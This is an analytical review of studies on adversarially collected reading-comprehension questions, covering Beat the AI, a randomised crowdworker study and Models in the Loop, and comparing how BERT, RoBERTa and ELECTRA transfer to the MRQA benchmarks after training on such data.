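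BERT's gain of 1.6 points equals the credit for about 16 questions on a test of this size. RoBERTa's gain is larger, but its SQuAD-trained versions varied a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. Neither figure accounts for which questions happened to be in the test. The safest reading is that BiDAF-beating questions are about as good as SQuAD questions for this purpose, and possibly better. Bartolo and colleagues tuned the models for every training set on a separate validation portion of Natural Questions. This keeps the comparison fair, but the scores don't show how the models would do on a source not used for tuning.

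The gains on DROP are much larger. Training on questions written to beat BiDAF, rather than on SQuAD, improves BERT by 21.7 points and RoBERTa by 16.0. The introduction to *Beat the AI* reports gains of more than 20 F1 points for both models, but the results table doesn't support that for RoBERTa. The smallest gain is 11.8 points, for RoBERTa trained on questions written to beat RoBERTa.

But DROP's question writers also had to beat a BiDAF model, so a gain on DROP is more like the gains on the three adversarial test sets than a gain on Natural Questions. Most of the DROP questions that Bartolo and colleagues examined ask for a comparison. Such questions are more common in the set written to beat BiDAF than in the other two adversarial sets, which probably explains why training on that set helps most on DROP.

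### Why a stronger model in the loop made the training data worse

When RoBERTa replaced BiDAF as the model that question writers tried to beat, a RoBERTa trained on the resulting questions scored 7.9 points lower on SQuAD and 5.3 lower on Natural Questions, but 1.1 points higher on the RoBERTa-beating questions. BERT scored 8.9 points lower on SQuAD, 7.4 lower on Natural Questions and 1.3 lower on the RoBERTa-beating questions. When used as the only training data, questions collected against BiDAF, the weakest model, gave the best results of the three adversarial sets on nearly every test.

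Bartolo and colleagues think the questions become less like those in SQuAD and Natural Questions as the model improves, because writers have to go further from ordinary questions to find something a strong model gets wrong. This is close to Bowman and Dahl's objection that selecting failures removes skills the model has already mastered, since a stronger model has mastered more of them. Bartolo and colleagues also raise the possibility that BERT and RoBERTa, like BiDAF, are limited in what they can learn from questions designed to beat them, in which case a better model might learn more from the same data.

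Faulty questions could also contribute to the eight-point loss on SQuAD. When Bartolo and colleagues had other people answer the validation and test questions, no one's answer matched the writer's for 12% of the questions written with BiDAF in the loop and 17% of those written with RoBERTa. They discarded those questions but didn't run this check on the training sets. If the training sets have similar rates, a model trained on the RoBERTa set learns from more wrong answers. A five-point increase seems too small to account for most of the loss, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the change in the questions.

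### Adding the questions to SQuAD

Training on SQuAD and the adversarial data together removes the loss on SQuAD. The next table gives RoBERTa's F1 after training on all of SQuAD, alone or with the adversarial training sets added.

| Training questions | SQuAD | BiDAF-beating | BERT-beating | RoBERTa-beating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD alone | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| SQuAD and BiDAF-beating | 86.7 | 69.7 | 57.3 | 42.4 |
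| SQuAD and BERT-beating | 86.7 | 70.1 | 59.0 | 43.7 |
| SQuAD and RoBERTa-beating | 86.5 | 70.6 | 59.5 | 45.9 |
| SQuAD and all three | 86.9 | 74.1 | 65.1 | 52.7 |

Each adversarial set makes up only about a tenth of the combined training data, but adding it raises RoBERTa's score on the questions that beat RoBERTa by 16 to 19 points. BERT's results are similar, and its SQuAD score also stays level, at about 87. In the invented example of the overlap rule, a small addition barely changed how often the rule held in the training data, but these results suggest that a small share of hard questions can still change a pre-trained model's answers considerably, at least on questions of the same kind.

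The adversarial sets also rank differently here. Adding the RoBERTa-beating questions now helps RoBERTa most on all three adversarial tests, though by narrow margins. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that a model trained on RoBERTa-beating questions alone overfits to them, and that adding many ordinary questions counteracts this. If so, a strong model in the loop is a poor choice for building a whole training set but a reasonable one for supplementing an existing set.

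Even when trained on all the data, RoBERTa scores 21 points below the human score of 73.7 on the RoBERTa-beating questions. The human score measures how closely one person's answers match the question writers' answers. On the BiDAF-beating questions, the gap is only about four points. BERT scores 54.2 on the RoBERTa-beating questions, slightly higher than RoBERTa, although RoBERTa does better on the other two adversarial sets. Some of the weaknesses that the writers found in RoBERTa therefore seem to remain after training on 30,000 adversarial questions.

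Bartolo and colleagues tested the augmented models only on SQuAD and the three adversarial sets. The stable SQuAD scores are reassuring for preserving existing accuracy, but a model that has just trained on 87,599 SQuAD questions would be expected to do well on SQuAD. Without results on Natural Questions or another unfamiliar source, we can't tell whether augmentation makes a model less brittle on ordinary data.

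### Other differences between the two kinds of data

The comparison set matches the adversarial sets in size and passages, but different people wrote it, about four years earlier and for different pay. Rajpurkar and colleagues recruited SQuAD's writers in the United States and Canada through the Daemo platform, asked them to spend four minutes on each paragraph, and paid $9 an hour, or 60 cents for up to five questions. Bartolo and colleagues recruited in those two countries and the United Kingdom, and paid $2 for up to five questions, which took their writers between nine and twelve minutes on average. They admitted only the 752 people who passed a training exercise, out of 1,386 who completed it.

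The two sets of instructions overlapped. In SQuAD's interface, writers were told to avoid the passage's wording and encouraged to ask hard questions. Bartolo and colleagues gave the same advice, warned that the AI was "quite smart", and added that each question should have only one answer in the passage. The shared advice therefore can't distinguish the adversarial data, but the extra time, the screening and the single-answer requirement might. Any of these could produce better training questions without a model in the loop.

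These differences affect the tests as well as the training data. The writers of the adversarial test questions had the same screening, interface and pay as the writers of the adversarial training questions. Models trained on adversarial data could benefit from this similarity, just as SQuAD-trained models do on SQuAD. Natural Questions is therefore the most informative of the six tests for the claim about brittleness. The benefit of adversarial data on that test is small and depends on using the weakest model in the loop.

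The experiment also has no training set that was both new and written without a model. Besides being adversarial, the adversarial questions are a second dataset, which the writers collected specifically from the failures of models trained on SQuAD. New questions of any kind might have corrected some of those failures. The comparison between the three adversarial sets is more reliable, because recruitment, pay and interface stayed the same while the model changed.

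The design lacks a group of writers who worked under the same conditions without a model to fool. Kaushik and colleagues later included such a group in their own study by randomly assigning writers to work with or without a model in the loop.

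## What happened when question writers were assigned at random?

Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned people to write questions with a model to fool (adversarial) or without one (standard), then trained models on the questions. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually scored higher on other adversarial tests but lower on the twelve MRQA sets than models trained on the standard questions. On the MRQA sets, BERT averaged about 10 EM points lower when trained only on questions that had fooled a model than when trained on standard questions. The gap was about 3 points when the adversarial training set also included unsuccessful attempts. In a smaller randomised comparison from the same year, adversarial training data led to higher scores on the MRQA sets. The results may differ partly because the share of training questions that fooled the model differed.

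### The design

The 741 question writers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. All lived in the United States and had completed at least 1,000 Mechanical Turk tasks, with an approval rate above 98%. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and a third saw no model. ELECTRA is a pre-trained model similar to BERT that learns by detecting words another model has swapped into a text.

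All three groups wrote questions about the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and followed nearly identical instructions. Writers earned $0.75 for writing five questions about a passage, which took two to three minutes in pilot studies. The adversarial writers earned another $0.15 for every question that fooled the model, so they could double their pay.

Random assignment removes most of the differences between writers that complicated the comparison in *Beat the AI*. The bonus still gave the two groups different incentives, since only the adversarial writers could earn more by trying harder.

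The passages came from a version of Natural Questions, the dataset of Google searches. Before the writing began, Kaushik and colleagues trained both models in the loop on 23,100 of its questions. BERT then scored 80.5 F1 and ELECTRA 81.2 on held-out questions of the same kind. Other workers checked about 20% of the new questions. If at least 20% of a writer's checked questions were faulty, Kaushik and colleagues discarded all of that writer's work. The project took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced more than 150,000 questions, about 50,000 from each group.

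### Three training sets from the same passages

A model trained on adversarial questions could differ from one trained on standard questions for two reasons. People may write differently when they are trying to fool a model, and the usual procedure then keeps only the questions that succeed. To separate these effects, Kaushik and colleagues took the passages on which at least one question had fooled BERT and built three training sets. If three of the five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, for example, each set received three questions about it:

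- The fooling-only set received the three that had fooled BERT.
- The random draw received three of the same five, chosen without regard to whether they had fooled BERT.
- The standard set received three of the five that the group without a model had written about that passage.

Each set therefore has 11,330 training questions about the same 3,412 passages. Kaushik and colleagues built similar sets of 14,556 questions from the attempts to fool ELECTRA, but all the results below are for the BERT-based sets. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on each set ten times and averaged the scores.

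### Results on adversarial questions

The first tests used the questions from *Beat the AI*, which other people had written about other passages. The table gives EM scores.

| Model | Training questions | RoBERTa-beating | BERT-beating | BiDAF-beating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Fooling-only | 11.0 | 14.6 | 25.1 |
| BERT | Random draw | 12.4 | 16.4 | 29.6 |
| BERT | Standard | 9.1 | 14.0 | 30.1 |
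| RoBERTa | Fooling-only | 21.9 | 30.2 | 46.3 |
| RoBERTa | Random draw | 21.3 | 31.3 | 48.0 |
| RoBERTa | Standard | 12.8 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| ELECTRA | Fooling-only | 13.8 | 18.8 | 29.1 |
| ELECTRA | Random draw | 14.8 | 22.3 | 34.8 |
| ELECTRA | Standard | 11.6 | 17.8 | 32.5 |

RoBERTa gains 6 to 11 points from each adversarial set. This result, obtained under better controls, supports the main finding of *Beat the AI*.

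BERT and ELECTRA benefit much less. BERT gains two or three points at most, and both models do worse on the BiDAF-beating questions after fooling-only training than after standard training.

Training on adversarial questions also did little to improve BERT's performance on questions of the same kind. On held-out questions that had fooled the original BERT, a new BERT scored 34.4 EM after training on 11,330 such questions and 33.6 after training on standard questions. RoBERTa scored 49.2 and 42.9 on the same test, so even on adversarial questions, the benefit depends heavily on which model is trained.

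### Results on the MRQA sets

The next table gives EM on the MRQA sets for BERT and RoBERTa. The last row is a simple average of the published scores.

| Test set | BERT, fooling-only | BERT, random draw | BERT, standard | RoBERTa, fooling-only | RoBERTa, random draw | RoBERTa, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 23.5 | 30.3 | 35.1 | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| DROP | 11.5 | 14.4 | 14.6 | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
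| DuoRC | 20.3 | 26.7 | 31.7 | 31.4 | 36.7 | 41.1 |
| HotpotQA | 27.2 | 37.5 | 41.2 | 46.5 | 50.7 | 52.0 |
| Natural Questions | 28.0 | 36.7 | 39.3 | 41.6 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| NewsQA | 22.7 | 29.6 | 32.0 | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| RACE | 15.1 | 18.4 | 19.7 | 28.2 | 31.6 | 29.5 |
| RelationExtraction | 51.5 | 61.3 | 63.2 | 67.0 | 71.0 | 72.6 |
| SearchQA | 6.1 | 8.6 | 10.6 | 15.3 | 17.0 | 24.9 |
| SQuAD | 42.6 | 51.9 | 56.4 | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
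| TextbookQA | 16.7 | 21.9 | 26.0 | 25.4 | 29.8 | 35.6 |
| TriviaQA | 16.1 | 24.7 | 28.6 | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |
| Average | 23.4 | 30.2 | 33.2 | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |

BERT scores higher on every set after standard training, by an average of 9.8 points over fooling-only training and 3.0 points over the random draw. The corresponding averages are 5.9 and 1.3 points for RoBERTa, and 6.4 and 1.4 for ELECTRA. Across the three models and twelve sets, standard training gives higher scores than fooling-only training in 34 of 36 comparisons and than the random draw in 32 of 36.

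BERT's 10-point drop probably overstates the harm from fooling-only data. Its scores after fooling-only training varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points on SQuAD, compared with 0.4 after standard training. Some runs may have trained badly. RoBERTa's standard deviation never exceeded 2.5 points on these tests, so its drop of about 6 points is a better estimate of that harm.

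The choice of ordinary data matters too. Kaushik and colleagues also trained the models on an equally large sample of the original Google searches. RoBERTa then averaged 44.3 on the MRQA sets, slightly higher than after training on the new standard questions. Compared with those questions, the searches raised its score on SearchQA by 8.9 points but lowered it on NewsQA by 7.7. Both gaps are much larger than the 1.3 points that separate the random draw from standard questions for RoBERTa. BERT and ELECTRA averaged lower after training on the searches than after training on any of the three new sets.

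### The exception

On DROP, RoBERTa scores 38.1 after training on the random draw and 24.4 after standard training. ELECTRA also scores 3.6 points higher with the random draw, while BERT does equally badly with both. DROP is itself an adversarial test of quantitative reasoning, and Kaushik and colleagues found more questions requiring numerical reasoning in their adversarial data.

But much of RoBERTa's 13.7-point advantage comes from an unusually low score after standard training. After training on the same number of Google searches, which nobody wrote to fool a model, it scored 34.7 on DROP, only 3.4 points lower than with the random draw and slightly higher than with the fooling-only set. The standard questions seem to have been poor preparation for DROP, perhaps because people who write quickly about a short passage rarely ask for a calculation.

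### Adding the questions to existing data

Kaushik and colleagues also tested augmentation on unfamiliar sources, which *Beat the AI* had not done. They added each of the three new sets to the 23,100 Google searches and again tested the models on the MRQA sets. The table gives EM scores.

| Model | Training questions | RoBERTa-beating | DROP | Average of the MRQA sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Searches alone | 6.0 | 7.8 | 20.2 |
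| BERT | Searches and fooling-only | 15.2 | 19.9 | 29.3 |
| BERT | Searches and random draw | 16.9 | 21.4 | 33.6 |
| BERT | Searches and standard | 9.4 | 19.4 | 35.4 |
| RoBERTa | Searches alone | 15.7 | 37.2 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa | Searches and fooling-only | 25.2 | 43.3 | 42.2 |
| RoBERTa | Searches and random draw | 24.6 | 46.5 | 47.0 |
| RoBERTa | Searches and standard | 16.1 | 40.2 | 47.7 |

For RoBERTa, adding the fooling-only questions to the ordinary data raises the score on RoBERTa-beating questions by 9.5 points but lowers the MRQA average by 4.4. The score falls on ten of the twelve MRQA sets, including a drop from 39.7 to 28.2 on SearchQA, so keeping the ordinary data does not prevent the loss. Accuracy on new questions of the original kind slips only from 73.5 to 72.6, and testing on those alone would miss most of the loss.

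The random draw is much less harmful. It raises RoBERTa's MRQA average slightly, and standard questions raise it only 0.7 points more. On DROP, the random draw adds 9.3 points to the score with searches alone, while standard questions add 3.0. This difference is better evidence of a specific benefit than the comparison without augmentation. A developer who cares about questions like those in DROP could reasonably choose the random draw.

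BERT gains from all three additions, probably because it had generalised so poorly from the searches alone. The three rank in the same order as they do for RoBERTa.

The published ELECTRA results for augmentation on the MRQA sets are unreliable. Most of ELECTRA's scores with the fooling-only questions are identical to BERT's, down to the decimal, and so are several of its scores with the standard questions. At least one model's figures must be wrong, and although BERT's look consistent with its other results, RoBERTa's are the safest to use because they don't duplicate another model's scores in this way.

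### Why the losses look larger than in 2020

The mildest results in *Beat the AI* came from training on questions that BiDAF got wrong, so the questions that BERT got wrong make a fairer comparison. When RoBERTa was trained on those instead of SQuAD, it scored 7.7 F1 points lower on SQuAD and 0.8 higher on Natural Questions. In the randomised study, training RoBERTa only on questions that fooled a model lowered its scores on SQuAD and Natural Questions by 4.6 and 5.1 points, respectively. The average losses are similar, at 3.5 points in the earlier study and 4.9 in the later one.

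The wider range of tests explains some of the rest. RoBERTa's largest EM losses from fooling-only training are 9 to 11 points, on NewsQA, TextbookQA, TriviaQA, DuoRC and SearchQA, none of which *Beat the AI* tested. The losses are about 6 points on SQuAD and Natural Questions, which it did test.

The studies do disagree about BERT. It lost an average of 4.8 F1 points on SQuAD and Natural Questions in the 2020 study and 11.4 in the randomised study. BERT's unstable training in the later study could explain part of the difference. The 2020 question writers had also passed a screening exercise and kept trying until they beat the model, whereas those in the randomised study wrote a fixed five questions in a few minutes.

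### Trying to fool a model and succeeding

Kaushik and colleagues favour the view that writing questions against a model matters more than whether those questions fool it. The adversarial tests seem to support this. In eight of the nine comparisons, training on the random draw works at least as well as training on the fooling-only questions, and in the ninth it is 0.6 points behind. If adversarial questions were useful because they fooled the model, mixing in unsuccessful attempts should have reduced the benefit.

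However, the dilution was mild. The random draw takes as many questions from each passage as fooled BERT, an average of 3.3 in the training set. With five attempts per passage, a randomly drawn question therefore has at least a 66% chance of having fooled BERT. The random draw and the fooling-only set must share most of their questions, so similar results on adversarial tests are weak evidence of how useful an unsuccessful attempt is.

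The MRQA results suggest that training only on questions that fooled the model lowers scores considerably. If the writing process were mainly responsible for the loss, the random draw should do almost as badly as the fooling-only set, since the same people wrote both under the same conditions. Instead, RoBERTa's score falls 1.3 points from standard questions to the random draw, and another 4.6 from the random draw to fooling-only questions. For all three models, roughly 70% to 80% of the total loss occurs in the second step, although that step replaces at most a third of the questions.

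The replaced questions are the ones BERT could answer, so they are easier on average. The loss from removing them is what we would expect from Bowman and Dahl's objection about mastered skills.

Wrong reference answers are another possible cause. About 13,600 of the roughly 50,000 attempts to fool BERT succeeded (27%), counting the questions set aside for validation and testing. If 5% of all attempts had a wrong reference answer, and BERT "failed" every one of them, these errors would make up 18% of the fooling-only questions. The 5% is only an illustration, but the checks would have allowed it. Kaushik and colleagues checked a fifth of the questions and removed writers only if their error rate reached 20%. The random draw would contain fewer such errors, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of mislabelling.

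### Limits of the randomised study

The study ran for only one round, and writers faced the same version of BERT or ELECTRA throughout, so it can't show what would happen if the model were trained on each batch of questions and writers then had to find new weaknesses.

The passages were only 100 words long, and short passages offer fewer plausible wrong answers. This may affect transfer, because the five MRQA datasets on which fooling-only training hurt RoBERTa most also have the longest passages, each averaging several hundred words. BERT and ELECTRA do not show this pattern, so passage length is at best a partial explanation.

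Some choices made after the random assignment also affect the comparison. All three training sets use only passages on which someone fooled BERT, which keeps the subject matter equal but makes the standard set different from what an ordinary collection project would produce. If every attempt had the same 27% chance of success, passages with at least one fooling question would average 1.7 of them, about half the average in the training set. Certain passages or certain writers must therefore have been much more likely to produce fooling questions. It is hard to tell which, because each group wrote about five questions per passage, which suggests that each passage had only one writer per group. If a few writers produced most of the fooling questions, the fooling-only set could have its own artefacts that reflect their habits.

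Removing careless writers could also have made the groups less comparable, particularly if people trying to earn a bonus made more mistakes.

Kaushik and colleagues report that BERT did significantly better when trained on standard rather than adversarial data on nine of the twelve MRQA sets, at the 5% level. But these tests only account for variation across ten training runs on the same questions. The difference would therefore probably survive retraining, but the tests don't show whether it would recur with questions from another few hundred writers.

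The sets are equal in size, but each BERT-fooling question cost about $0.70 in writers' pay, at $0.15 per attempt plus the bonus, against $0.15 for a standard question. The same money would have bought more than four times as many standard questions, so a comparison at equal cost would probably have favoured standard data more strongly.

### A second comparison with the opposite result

*Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) also assigned writers at random. The study mainly tested whether software that suggests questions helped writers, but two of its twenty groups worked without suggestions, one with a model to fool and one without. Each group produced 2,000 training questions. The model was an ELECTRA already trained on SQuAD, AdversarialQA and machine-generated adversarial questions. Writers earned a bonus for fooling it but could submit questions that did not. Only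 1.86% of the adversarial questions, about 37 in 2,000, fooled the model and passed validation.

A new ELECTRA model trained on the adversarial questions averaged 58.8 F1 on the twelve MRQA sets, compared with 52.0 for one trained on the standard questions, and it scored higher on every set. The largest gains were on SearchQA, from 16.5 to 36.6, and DROP, from 28.1 to 43.4, while the SQuAD score barely changed. Leaving out SearchQA and DROP reduces the average gain from 6.9 points to 4.7. When Bartolo and colleagues added 2,000 SQuAD questions to each training set, the adversarially trained model still scored higher, at 60.1 compared with 56.1.

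The paper does not report how much results varied between training runs, and that variation could be large with so few examples. The groups that did receive suggestions provide a partial check. In three pairs of groups, both groups used the same suggestion software, trained only on SQuAD, but only one group also had a model to fool. Training on that group's questions gave a higher MRQA average in every pair, by 4.0, 0.7 and 5.2 points. The advantage of adversarial questions is therefore probably not an accident of one run, though the 6.9-point gain may be somewhat high.

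Both studies trained the large version of ELECTRA, so their scores are roughly comparable. The next table averages F1 over eleven MRQA sets. It leaves out TriviaQA because one of the first study's published F1 scores for ELECTRA on that set looks like an error.

| Training questions | Kaushik and colleagues (11,330 questions) | *Models in the Loop* (2,000 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50.1 | 51.6 |
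| Adversarial, random draw | 48.8 | not applicable |
| Adversarial, fooling-only | 44.4 | not applicable |
| Adversarial, all kept | not applicable | 58.5 |

The standard questions give similar results in the two studies, but the results for the adversarial questions differ by about 10 points or more. An explanation should therefore focus more on how the two projects obtained their adversarial questions than on how they trained or tested their models.

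The studies differ most obviously in the share of questions that fooled the model, which was 100% in one of Kaushik and colleagues' sets, at least about two thirds in the other, and under 2% in *Models in the Loop*. One possible explanation for both results is that trying to fool a model leads people to write more useful questions, but keeping mainly the successes leaves a narrow and error-prone selection. This would also fit a pattern in *Models in the Loop*. Among the sixteen groups that had a model to fool, the three with the lowest fooling rates, all under 2.5%, produced the three highest MRQA averages, and the two with the highest rates, about 9.5%, came near the bottom. But the groups also received different kinds of suggestion, so the pattern is only weak support.

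Validation could matter as much. Bartolo and colleagues had three other people check every question, which would have removed many of the wrong answers that Kaushik and colleagues' sampling could miss. They also note that adversarial data tends to help more when there is little training data, probably because the examples are more varied. A gain with 2,000 training questions might therefore shrink or disappear with 11,330.

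Kaushik and colleagues released their data, including the questions that failed to fool a model, so a more direct test is possible. Roughly 36,000 of the questions written against BERT did not fool it. Comparing a model trained on a sample of these with one trained on an equal number of standard questions about the same passages would show what effect trying to fool a model has on the training data's value when the questions fail to do so.

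## What kinds of questions do people write when they try to fool a model?

People who try to fool a model reuse less of the passage's wording and ask for dates and names less often. More of their questions require recognizing a paraphrase, making an inference or using outside knowledge. More of the questions that end up in the dataset are also faulty, because the software doesn't distinguish a writer's mistake from a model's. The different question types or the faults could explain why models trained on these questions often do worse on ordinary ones, and the experiments only partly separate the two explanations.

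### Wording and reasoning

Bartolo and colleagues measured the longest run of words that each question shares with its passage. It averages 3.0 words in SQuAD, 2.2 in the questions that beat BiDAF, 2.1 in those that beat BERT and 2.0 in those that beat RoBERTa. Most of the drop is between SQuAD and the questions that beat BiDAF, the weakest of the three models. SQuAD's writers were different people working under different conditions, so the presence of a model may not explain the whole drop. Answers also get longer, from an average of 2.6 words in SQuAD to 3.2 in the RoBERTa set, and fewer of them are dates, names or numbers.

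They then labelled 100 questions from each dataset by hand, giving each up to three of thirteen labels for what a reader has to do. The passage states the answer almost word for word for 57 of the SQuAD questions, 42 of those from Natural Questions and only 8 from the BiDAF-beating set. Paraphrase, outside knowledge and inference in several steps are all more common in the adversarial sets than in SQuAD, and the last two become more common still as the model in the loop gets stronger. The earlier question about the family that Tamara de Lempicka married into, for example, needs several steps. The table shows other types.

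| Type | What the passage states | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | Maududi was an important early twentieth-century figure in India's Islamic revival | "Who was an important early figure in the Islamic revival in India?" |
| Paraphrase | Seamans established an ad-hoc committee | "Who created the ad-hoc committee?" |
| Outside knowledge | The cast included Tommy Lee Jones, Melanie Griffith, Sting and Sean Bean | "Which musician was featured in the film Stormy Monday?" |
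| Comparison | Watson became chair in 1997 and Bolin in 1988 | "Who was elected earlier, Robert Watson or Bert Bolin?" |
| Numerical | Africans will make up at least 30% of a conference's delegates | Which continent will supply nearly a third of the participants? |

Comparisons make up 11 of the 100 questions sampled from the BiDAF set, but only 1 in the BERT set and 3 in the RoBERTa set. BiDAF is probably worse at comparisons than the other two models, and writers seem to have found and used this weakness.

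The randomised study by Kaushik and colleagues gives a cleaner comparison with standard questions, and the next table shows its percentages. The numerical rows come from hand-labelled samples of 100 questions, and the others from validation sets of 1,130 questions for BERT and 1,456 for ELECTRA.

| Model in the loop | Kind of question | Standard | Random draw | Fooling-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
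| BERT | Begins with "what" | 37 | 44 | 52 |
| BERT | Begins with "who" | 19 | 16 | 14 |
| BERT | Begins with "when" | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| BERT | Numerical reasoning | 7 | 18 | 11 |
| ELECTRA | Begins with "what" | 37 | 43 | 44 |
| ELECTRA | About dates | 15 | 11 | 6 |
| ELECTRA | Numerical reasoning | 10 | 9 | 8 |

The random draw includes questions whether or not they fooled the model, so it shows roughly what people wrote. With BERT in the loop, the share of "when" questions falls from 13% to 9% in the random draw because people wrote fewer of them, and to 4% in the fooling-only column because BERT could answer many of those they did write. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that writers noticed which types of question the model handled well and stopped asking them.

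The rise in numerical questions from 7 to 18 in the BERT samples is probably real, but these questions are no more common among the questions that fooled BERT than among all attempts. Writers may have expected arithmetic to fool BERT more often than it did. Numerical questions did not increase with ELECTRA in the loop.

### Difficult questions and faulty ones

Some questions that fool a model aren't difficult. ELECTRA wrongly answered a question about who directed the first two episodes of the television series *Six*, even though the passage names the director in nearly the same words as the question. Other questions are badly posed. For example, "What is Lothal and its ancient location?" fooled BERT, but it asks for two things, and the writer could highlight only one span as the answer.

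In other cases, the model's answer may have been right. One question recorded as fooling BERT asks where the workers of a new Indian stock exchange will come from. Their previous employer appears in the passage as both "Bombay Stock Exchange" and "BSE". If the writer highlighted one name and BERT returned the other, the software would record a failure because the two answers share no words. A writer who earns a bonus for each failure would have little reason to dispute the result.

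Bartolo and colleagues counted a validation or test question as answerable if at least one person who checked it gave the same answer as its writer. The share of answerable questions fell from 87.95% with BiDAF in the loop to 82.63% with RoBERTa. The third row of the table below is the product of the two rows above it.

| | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that beat the model (%) | 59.4 | 47.1 | 44.0 |
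| Winning questions that failed the check (%) | 12.1 | 14.6 | 17.4 |
| Failed questions per 100 attempts | 7.2 | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| Human F1 on the remaining test questions | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |
| Human EM on the remaining test questions | 62.6 | 63.9 | 58.7 |

Writers produced about seven such questions per 100 attempts, whichever model they faced. These questions make up a larger share of the dataset when the model is stronger, mainly because a stronger model makes fewer real errors. If this continues, adversarial data will get noisier as models improve, even if writers are just as careful.

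The check is only a rough measure of validity. It rejects a sound question that three people find too hard, and keeps an ambiguous one if a single person happens to choose the writer's answer. Even among the questions that passed, fewer than two in three people gave exactly the writer's answer. The lower human F1 on the RoBERTa set could reflect harder questions, remaining ambiguity, or longer answers whose boundaries are easier to dispute.

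*Beat the AI* only spot-checked its training questions, and the number of tasks checked grew slowly with a writer's output, from 11 for someone who had completed 100 to 16 for someone who had completed 1,000. Kaushik and colleagues also relied on spot checks. In both studies, a writer could get a tenth of the questions wrong and stay. Of the studies discussed so far, only *Models in the Loop* had people check every training question.

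### Hard for models but fair to people

A good adversarial question should defeat models without defeating people. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, propose a measure of this called AdvScore. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, which estimates the probability p that a person or model answers a question correctly:

p = σ(γ(β − θ))

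Here β is the skill of the person or model, θ is the question's difficulty, and γ is how strongly success depends on skill. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If skill equals difficulty, p is 50%. The score for a question is then

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

The margin μ is a typical above-average person's probability of success minus a typical above-average model's. The penalty δ is the spread of the predicted probabilities among the most skilled people, and the bonus κ rises from 0 towards 1 as γ increases. A positive score means people do better than models.

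Sung and colleagues intend δ to penalise ambiguity, but it contributes little to the penalty. They expect γ to be near 0 for an ambiguous question, such as one asking for the capital of Georgia, which could be Atlanta or Tbilisi. Everyone's predicted probability is then about 50%, so δ is near 0 too. The question still gets a low score, but only because the margin is also near 0.

They applied the measure to four datasets, using models released up to 2024. AdvQA, their own set of trivia questions, scored 0.31, and TrickMe, an older set of quiz questions that people wrote to fool models, scored 0.13. FM2, a set of claims to fact-check, scored −0.07, and Bamboogle, a set of general-knowledge questions, scored −0.21, so models did better than people on both. TrickMe had the highest score in 2020 but fell sharply as newer models entered the comparison, so even fair questions can stop being adversarial.

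In early trials for AdvQA, crowdworkers often wrote ambiguous questions, so Sung and colleagues recruited experienced trivia writers and had an expert edit their work. Of 399 questions, 182 reached the final set, though some of the others may have been left out only because they didn't fit into the eight 30-question tournaments used for testing. One question in the final set asks which play you get by taking four from a group that includes Barnard and Smith. These are two of the Seven Sisters colleges, so the answer is presumably *Three Sisters*. The question is fair to a trivia player, but it isn't much like an ordinary question.

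Sung and colleagues did not score AdversarialQA or the questions from the randomised study, so it is unclear how much of those questions' difficulty is fair. AdvScore also rates how well questions work in a test, and questions that score well may not be good training examples.

### Three explanations for poor transfer

Because writers favour some types of question and avoid others, training on their questions should improve a model's scores on tests made up mostly of the favoured types and lower them where the avoided types are common. The gains on DROP fit this pattern, since about 60% of the DROP questions that Bartolo and colleagues labelled are comparisons, a type that writers favoured.

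Lower overlap with the passage doesn't seem to explain why RoBERTa does worse on SQuAD after training on adversarial questions. The longest run of words shared by question and passage is 0.8 words shorter in the BiDAF-beating set than in SQuAD, and literal answers nearly disappear, yet training on that set instead of SQuAD lowers RoBERTa's SQuAD score by only 2.8 F1 points. In the RoBERTa-beating set, the shared run is only another 0.2 words shorter, but the score drops another 7.9 points. The extra loss must come from something else, such as the increase in questions that need outside knowledge and multi-step inference, or the increase in faulty questions.

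Label noise should lower accuracy on any properly checked test, whatever its question types. In the randomised study, switching from the random draw to only questions that fooled the model lowered RoBERTa's score by 4.6 EM points on the MRQA sets, but by less than one point on average on the three checked adversarial tests. This suggests that the main cause was the changed mix of question types rather than noise. The evidence isn't conclusive, because practice on harder questions could have offset the harm from noise on the adversarial tests.

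The questions that fooled ELECTRA don't separate the two explanations, because both predict a smaller loss than for the questions that fooled BERT. Training on the ELECTRA set instead of standard questions lowered RoBERTa's average on the MRQA sets by 2.3 points, compared with 5.9 for the BERT set. The ELECTRA set is larger, its share of "what" questions is closer to that of standard questions, and it should be less noisy, since 35% of attempts fooled ELECTRA and only 27% fooled BERT.

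The remaining possibility is that the questions are too hard to learn from in small numbers. This would explain the results for BiDAF, which learned almost nothing from 10,000 adversarial questions alone but benefited when SQuAD was added. It may also explain why BERT's results in the randomised study varied widely between runs after training only on questions that fooled a model. It doesn't explain the results for RoBERTa, which learned enough from about 11,000 such questions to improve on other adversarial tests while getting worse on ordinary ones.

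For RoBERTa, the changed mix of question types is the best-supported explanation, and noise probably adds to the damage. Neither study ran the experiments needed to settle the question. To test the mix, researchers could select standard questions in the same proportions of each type as the adversarial set and see whether training on them causes the same losses. To test for noise, they could check every adversarial training question, remove the faulty ones, and compare the effect with that of removing the same number at random. Training on increasing amounts of adversarial data would show whether difficulty is a problem only in small sets.

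### Editing questions instead of writing them

Kaushik and colleagues suggest having writers edit an existing question until the model fails. This should keep the mix of topics and question types closer to the original data, though they did not test it.

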